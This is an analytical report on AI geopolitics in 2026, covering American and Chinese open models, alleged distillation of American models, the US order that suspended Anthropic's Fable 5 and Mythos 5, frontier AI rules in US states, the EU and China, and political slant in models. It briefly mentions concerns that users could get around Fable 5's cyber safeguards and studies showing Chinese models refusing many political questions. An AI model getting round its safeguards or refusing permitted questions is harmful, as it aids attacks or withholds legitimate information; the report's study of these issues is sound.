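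Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi won on eight of the nine public ones. The private results are harder to inflate because developers can prepare a model for public tests. But Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, and it designed Ergo for that kind of work. On Amazon's software test, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi cost $1.58, so an American open model can now match a Chinese one on price.

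Nvidia, Meta and the American start-up Thinking Machines also released open models in the autumn. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November, compared with 153.6 million for Qwen in February alone.

These releases may win customers back from Chinese developers, but they will not reduce leakage, because people in China can download Ergo as easily as Americans can. American open models give Chinese developers something new to study and adapt. Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's open Llama models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

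### The dispute over distillation

American AI companies have accused Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The practice is common worldwide and is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems.

The American government took up the accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the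 companies' model development. They also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek could have used those two only for later versions. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so the data could have affected only the last stage of K3's training.

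Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July, when US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu. The Chinese officials called it a standard technique in AI development, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

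The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three have an interest in the answer, because the case for tighter restrictions is stronger if copying explains most of the progress, while Chinese developers deserve more of the credit if it explains little.

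The amount of distilled data does not show how much it improved a model. Ten billion tokens of distilled answers would be about 0.03 percent of the 35 trillion tokens Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. But developers use such answers mostly in post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model works through a problem. The agencies published no estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without the American data.

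Chinese models do much better on programming tests than on science tests, as one would expect if their developers had copied selected skills. But Ergo has the same weakness in science, and so does GPT-5.5, a closed American model of the previous generation. The pattern may simply reflect which subjects are harder for models of that level.

The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5, among other models. In Amazon's results, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 solved 36.9 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, nearly three times as many as GPT-5.5. Imitation alone would not normally produce such a lead, so Z.ai probably added a good deal of its own work or distilled several models. But GPT-5.5 did better on two of Amazon's three private tests, so part of GLM 5.3's lead could come from preparation for public tests.

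The evidence makes it likely that distillation helped Chinese developers catch up faster and with less computing power, but it does not support the claim that distillation is the main reason for their progress. A better test would come if Chinese developers lost access to American models for several months while keeping the same chips.

### What would reduce the leakage

American developers can make distillation harder without withdrawing their models. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers share information about suspicious customers and subtly change the answers that suspected distillers receive. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers.

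Keeping the best American models for internal use would prevent copying more effectively, because nobody can distil a model without seeing its answers. Chinese developers would have to learn from older American models or make more discoveries themselves, and the production gap would probably grow. But American companies would lose the revenue from their best models, and their own customers would lose access too.

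Leakage in the other direction would shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. Alibaba, the largest of them, kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed when it launched the model in November 2026, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, as Stan reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). When it launched Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, that August, it promised to publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters. Customers can pay $1.50 per million input tokens to use Qwen4-Max, but they need Alibaba's permission, just as they need Anthropic's to use Claude.

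Alibaba has a commercial reason to close its best model. When a developer publishes weights, other cloud companies can sell access to the model and keep the income. In July, Goldman Sachs suggested a compromise in which Chinese developers would charge cloud platforms for hosting their open models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). The fees would bring in money from large hosts, but private users could still download the weights.

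The Chinese government could also restrict the publication of open-weight models. Xi Jinping called for open source in a speech in July 2026, and many observers took this as a firm commitment. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next said AI must be kept secure and controllable. An open model can help anyone plan a cyberattack, including one on China. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

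One closed Chinese flagship model has made little difference to users abroad so far, because Moonshot still publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's best model on the Artificial Analysis index. If Moonshot also stopped publishing, companies that run Chinese models on their own computers would keep the versions they have, but those versions would fall further behind each month. European companies would then depend more on Mistral and on American open models such as Ergo.

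## The American order of June 2026 that cut off two Anthropic models

A closed model is available only as long as its developer and the developer's government allow it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, but governments that relied on American AI had seen how quickly they could lose access.

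### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which anyone could buy, has stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers find them. Anthropic had also offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

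Official American policy at the time relied on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit new models for safety testing 30 days before release. It explicitly barred mandatory government licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials worried that people could get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cyberattacks. The letter required a licence to send either model to any country or give any "foreign person" access, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither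 a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also applied to some Anthropic employees.

Anthropic's weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Some businesses could not tell immediately whether the order affected them, because a sales platform or coding tool can send requests to a model in the background. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to trace all such connections and check which foreign employees could use them.

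Access returned in stages. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the number of approved organisations comes from The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | the public | a small number of Glasswing partners |
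| 12 to 26 June | no customers | no customers |
| 26 to 30 June | no customers | more than 100 approved American organisations |
| from 1 July | the public, worldwide | approved American organisations, with foreign partners still under discussion |

The exemption of 26 June covered the approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 even though the French government could not. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, but only to a short list of partners approved by the US government. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, without a formal order.

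When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The department can restrict access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### A letter instead of a rule

The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. Writing a rule can take months, partly because the public can normally comment on it. But the department's export control bureau, BIS, can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, binds only the company that receives it and can remain confidential. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had used such letters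 to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

A letter is quick to issue but gets less outside review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A letter also does not apply to the recipient's competitors, and Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

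The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS act when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to people from every country, and the law firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds so broadly.

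### Why control of access was new

Export law was written for things that one party transfers to another. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was not enforced, covered some models' weights, but a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers.

BIS had treated this kind of remote use as outside its authority. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

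For foreigners inside the United States, the order relied on the deemed export doctrine, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question "releases" the model. The government's most likely reply is that rivals can use the answers for distillation, training their own models on them. But the export regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished computer program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

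Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled product, and some of a model's answers could fit that definition. This argument would support a ban on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

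Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, leaving that question unresolved.

### Whether the order was aimed at foreigners

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's case. He said that a partner trusted by both sides showed officials a serious problem, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, so the administration used the export control as a last resort. Anthropic considered the problem minor and the response disproportionate.

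Anthropic had also helped make the government's case by describing its first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps calling its product a weapon should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with clear standards and a fair process.

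Critics suspected a personal motive for the June order. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, also found it absurd to bar Britons from American models while allowing the sale of advanced chips to China.

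The order makes more sense as an attempt to stop a release everywhere. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export law because it was available. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release before they sent the letter. The executive order had also just ruled out compulsory licences at home. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, likewise rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. This is only partly reassuring for allies, because they lost access whether or not they were the target.

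### How far allied countries fell behind

The order moved Anthropic's foreign customers overnight from a three-day-old model to a 15-day-old one, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released on 28 May according to the list of releases reproduced in *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*. Release dates understate the loss because selected organisations had been using an earlier Mythos model since April. If that model was already at least as good as Opus 4.8, as seems likely, the access gap was about two months.

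The loss was smaller for most work, with cyber defence the main exception. AI Frontiers judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was still on sale, was comparable to Fable 5, and noted that most tasks in the European economy did not need the best model. A longer ban, or one that covered every American developer, would have done much more damage.

For the first two weeks, Americans lost access to the models too. A gap in access between the United States and its allies opened on 26 June, when only American organisations regained Mythos 5, and part of that gap remained after the order ended. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had given vetted partners the improved Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases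 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), but ENISA did not have it, which left the agency about three months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before it was released.

### Reactions in allied capitals

The European Commission responded that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. It then had to negotiate with the White House for access to a commercial product, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes. When the controls ended, a Commission spokesperson welcomed further talks with Anthropic about Mythos but said the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation".

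European politicians from rival parties drew similar conclusions. Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders also called for European AI. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, disagreed, arguing that Europe was better off without such risky models. The EU was already preparing laws to reduce its dependence on American technology, and the order strengthened the view behind those laws that the United States was an unreliable supplier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

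The British government asked for an exemption, but a source told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone, which they did for Fable 5. In South Korea, the founder of the AI company Upstage called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan considered turning to OpenAI for its cyber defences, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Changing supplier would protect Japan against a dispute with one company, but OpenAI is subject to the same export law.

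### Chinese developers and the search for substitutes

The order did not change official access in China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models, but it gave Chinese developers a selling point abroad. Z.ai began rolling out its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The company said in a social media post that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose more than 30 percent the following Monday, though investors were also reacting to the new model.

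Several former American officials think unpredictable controls will push buyers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off. Saif Khan, who advised the commerce secretary on technology, expects much of the world to prefer them "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that earlier strict controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption also led buyers to look for alternatives, even inferior ones. He thinks loose controls fail too, because the technology then reaches rivals.

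It is hard to tell how many customers the order drove away. The four most used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week that ended with the order. Price is enough to explain much of that, since a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The order probably mattered more to governments and large companies choosing a long-term supplier, and their decisions will not show up in weekly usage figures.

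### Models that never go on sale

The rule on renting chips that BIS released in November 2026 does not cover models, so it does not settle whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question is an export.

By then, foreign customers risked losing access even without an order. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

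Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing its best models. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The companies could also sell products built on an internal model, for example in science or mathematics, without giving customers direct access to the model.

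Internal use would widen the access gap for everyone outside the companies, Americans included. If the best internal model were six months ahead of the best public one, a bank in Chicago and a bank in Milan would both be six months behind. Their governments might not be equally far behind, because under the June executive order American agencies are expected to see important new models before any other partner, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes. Some allied agencies also test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute did so with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web. But these agencies would get access after the American ones.

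Foreign governments would also have fewer ways to object. They could lobby the White House against the June order, and a customer could challenge it in court, but a company does not normally have to sell a product it considers unsafe. Open-weight models would limit how far other countries could fall behind. When DeepSeek released V4, it said it was three to six months behind the frontier, so countries that lost every closed American model could still download one about that far behind. The gap would be larger if the American companies' internal models had moved further ahead.

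## One model under American, European and Chinese rules

A company that sells its best model has to follow different rules in each region. Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in annual revenue wants to offer a new model, and a chatbot built on it, in the United States, the EU and China in January 2027. The developer used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model and will keep the weights on its own servers. In the United States it mainly has to publish documents and report accidents. In the EU it also answers to a regulator that can demand access to the model and impose fines of hundreds of millions of dollars. In China it needs official approval before the public can use the chatbot, which it probably won't get.

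### The United States: three state laws and little federal law

No federal law requires the company to test its model or get permission to release it. The safety testing in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary. A 2025 order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", which affects the company only if it sells to the government. The Commerce Department could still intervene with a letter, as it did against Anthropic.

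In the United States, state laws impose most of the binding duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The example company exceeds both thresholds.

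The company must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it operates in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It must also publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each new model must come with a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The technical document developers usually publish with a model satisfies this requirement, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

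After release, New York gives the company 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. But the definition of an incident is narrow. In New York, stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death, injury or one of the catastrophes the law describes. New York also requires a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risks the company finds when using frontier models internally, so the law covers models that never go on sale.

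Illinois starts with lighter requirements. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from 2027, but companies don't need a safety framework or independent audits until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). No other state requires such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are small for the example company, which earns $1 million in less than half an hour. New York can impose $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state had planned fines ten times as high but cut them to bring the law closer to California's, which caps fines at $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois uses the same amounts as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level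 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger reasons to comply than the fines.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). A developer is unlikely to give up that much business or to write separate safety procedures for the rest of the country, so lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine consider the three laws a de facto national standard.

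Congress could still override state AI laws, a step lawyers call federal pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

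Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any AI law will have to survive a presidential veto. A strict federal law is therefore unlikely before 2029, so the company should plan for the state laws to apply.

### The European Union: duties before release and a regulator afterwards

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market. The example model's training compute is 40 times this threshold. The threshold also applies to much weaker models. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, for example, is roughly at the EU threshold but far below the American one.

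The company's first deadline comes long before the launch. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It can argue that its model is not among the most capable and should be exempt, but the Commission decides.

Before release, the company must appoint a representative in the EU, prepare technical documents for regulators and business customers, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training material. Because the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it under attack, reduce the dangers it finds, and protect the weights from theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

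Most large developers have promised to meet these duties by following the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the code, a developer must send a safety report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for approval. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and ten for a death. Unlike New York's rules, the code requires developers to report a theft of the model's weights even if nobody gets hurt.

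The chatbot must also tell people that they are dealing with AI, and its text, images and sound must carry marks that other software can detect. Services on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks, but a service launched in January must have them from the first day.

The act's rules for "high-risk" uses are not yet in force. The EU delayed them in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The rules for uses such as hiring, marking exams and granting credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A bank could therefore use the new model to assess loan applications for most of 2027 without meeting these rules, although data protection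 and consumer law would still apply.

The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose developers didn't intend such use but failed to take reasonable precautions against it, so the company needs working safeguards if its chatbot can edit photographs.

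The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes or have the model withdrawn from the market (European Commission, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For the example company, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times New York's fine for a first violation.

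These powers depend on a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Researchers and campaigners complained in an open letter that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

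A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff could still have to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines also cover a model that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product it sells in the EU, such as a service that runs on the model.

### China: approval before the public can use it

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China but exempt research and a company's internal use. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model without the approval it would need to launch a chatbot.

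A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes general chatbots, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The filing works much like a licence, because officials test the service and can refuse to register it. These requirements apply regardless of how much computation was used to train the model.

China's cybersecurity standards committee described what the assessment involves in a document published in February 2024. The developer must check samples of its training material and discard any source in which more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from undermining state power to infringing copyright. When reviewers put 1,000 of the questions to the model, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The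 model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The second limit stops developers from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. A national standard with similar tests followed in November 2025.

Since September 2025, providers in China have also had to label generated material, visibly and in the file's metadata. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The EU also requires hidden marks, so one technical system could handle much of the labelling for both China and the EU.

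Data would be harder to handle. China's laws require companies to keep some data in the country and get approval before sending it abroad, and they give the security services access to data held by Chinese organisations. The Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026) notes that the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. The company could receive an American order to hand over conversations that Chinese law forbids it to export.

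The Interim Measures do not ban foreign models outright, but they let the CAC have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. The 2024 document also directed companies that build on someone else's model to use one already filed with the authorities, and no leading American model is known to have completed the filing. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the *Financial Times* that foreign companies would face a long and difficult approval process unless they worked with Chinese partners. Apple chose to work with Alibaba, whose chairman confirmed in February 2025 that iPhones in China would use the company's AI.

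The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their models in China, so the example company can realistically either use a Chinese model in its product there or stay out of the market. The table compares its position in the three places.

| | American states | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | 10²⁶ training operations; more above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ training operations | offering a chatbot to the public |
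| Main step before release | publish a framework and a report | notify the Commission; send the AI Office a safety report | pass an assessment and register |
| Power to stop the model | none in these laws | withdrawal from the market | refusal or suspension |
| Highest fine | $1 million to $3 million per violation | $600 million | depends on the law; up to 5 percent of turnover for serious misuse of personal data |

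### AI products that reached Europe late

American companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU. The table lists four well-known cases, with the date of each product's first American release.

| Product | United States | EU | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | almost 4 months | the Irish data regulator wanted more information about privacy |
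| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | a dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | the Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | not licensed to EU developers | no release | "unpredictable" regulation |

The companies usually blamed these delays on data protection law or the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open their systems to competitors. Companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for delays partly caused by unfinished software or translation. None of the delays was mainly about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

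The cause of Apple's delay is unusually easy to check, because Apple Intelligence was available on Macs in the EU from October 2024, while the iPhone version was held back. The Digital Markets Act covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so the law, or Apple's response to it, probably caused the delay. This comparison does not show whether Apple could have complied sooner.

The affected products were mostly consumer features that use personal data or come built into a large platform. Businesses in the EU can generally buy frontier models as soon as Americans can, although an American order cut off their access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. So far, European rules have delayed some consumer products by months but have hardly delayed the models themselves.

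Llama 3.2 is the exception among models, and it shows how weakly a licence controls published weights. A student in Lyon could download a copy from someone else with little risk, but a large European company would have had to justify to its lawyers the use of software it had no right to use.

### Whether rules hold back Europe's own developers

Delays affect what Europeans can use, and strict rules could also make European companies less able to build AI. Most of the evidence is old and indirect, and concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

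In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but the economists argue that nobody can tell beforehand which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches will produce fewer successful apps. In their model, the law eventually reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third. Google was also tightening its store rules during those years, which makes it harder to isolate how much of the decline the law caused.

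Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) study a case closer to AI in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, using seven years of records from a large cloud provider. Compared with similar American companies, European ones cut their data storage by 26 percent and their computing by 15 percent in response to the GDPR. They estimate that the law had the same effect as making data 20 percent more expensive. Some of the reduction in storage and computing was intended, since companies that delete customer records they don't need will store less. The companies in the study were ordinary cloud customers, whereas a frontier developer trains mostly on text from the public web, so its costs could have risen by more or by much less.

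The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that divided national markets, a shortage of risk capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and less success in attracting foreign talent explain more of Europe's lag than regulation does. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that the remaining barriers between EU countries work like a tariff of 44 percent on goods and 110 percent on services. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, although Draghi also blamed excessive regulation.

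The size of the gap supports Bradford's explanation. The United States has more than 14 times as much AI computing power as the EU, and a 20 percent rise in the cost of data cannot explain that difference. China also has stricter rules for launching a chatbot than the EU, yet its best model is far ahead of Europe's. Regulation could still matter indirectly if investors avoid European start-ups because they expect legal trouble, but nobody has measured that effect for the AI Act.

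Lin, Hua and Ying (2026) go further in *The AI triad*, claiming that the three regions' policies are creating "irreversible" differences in technology. A comparison of three regions cannot separate the effect of policy from that of money, chips or market size. The claim also fits hardware better than models, since many American companies now build on Chinese open weights.

### How models from different regions answer political questions

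Chinese content rules change what models write. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how Chinese and American models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, they wrote less and made more factual errors. The differences were smaller on less sensitive subjects.

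The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI is hardly neutral, but it ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, so the slant was in the model itself and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

Models' answers also differ when none of them refuses a question. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models to describe thousands of political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Western and non-Western models gave different assessments of people involved in geopolitical conflicts. The same model also gave different assessments in Chinese and in English, which suggests that some of the variation comes from the texts available in each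 language. There is less evidence about European models, because Mistral is often the only one in the sample and researchers tend to group it with the American models.

The Policy Center for the New South expects such differences to grow. It argues that European privacy law and Chinese information control will produce separate bodies of data, and that models trained on them will contradict each other and deepen mistrust between countries. This prediction is plausible, but Chinese developers now train on a great deal of foreign text, and some also train on American models' answers, which should make the models more alike.

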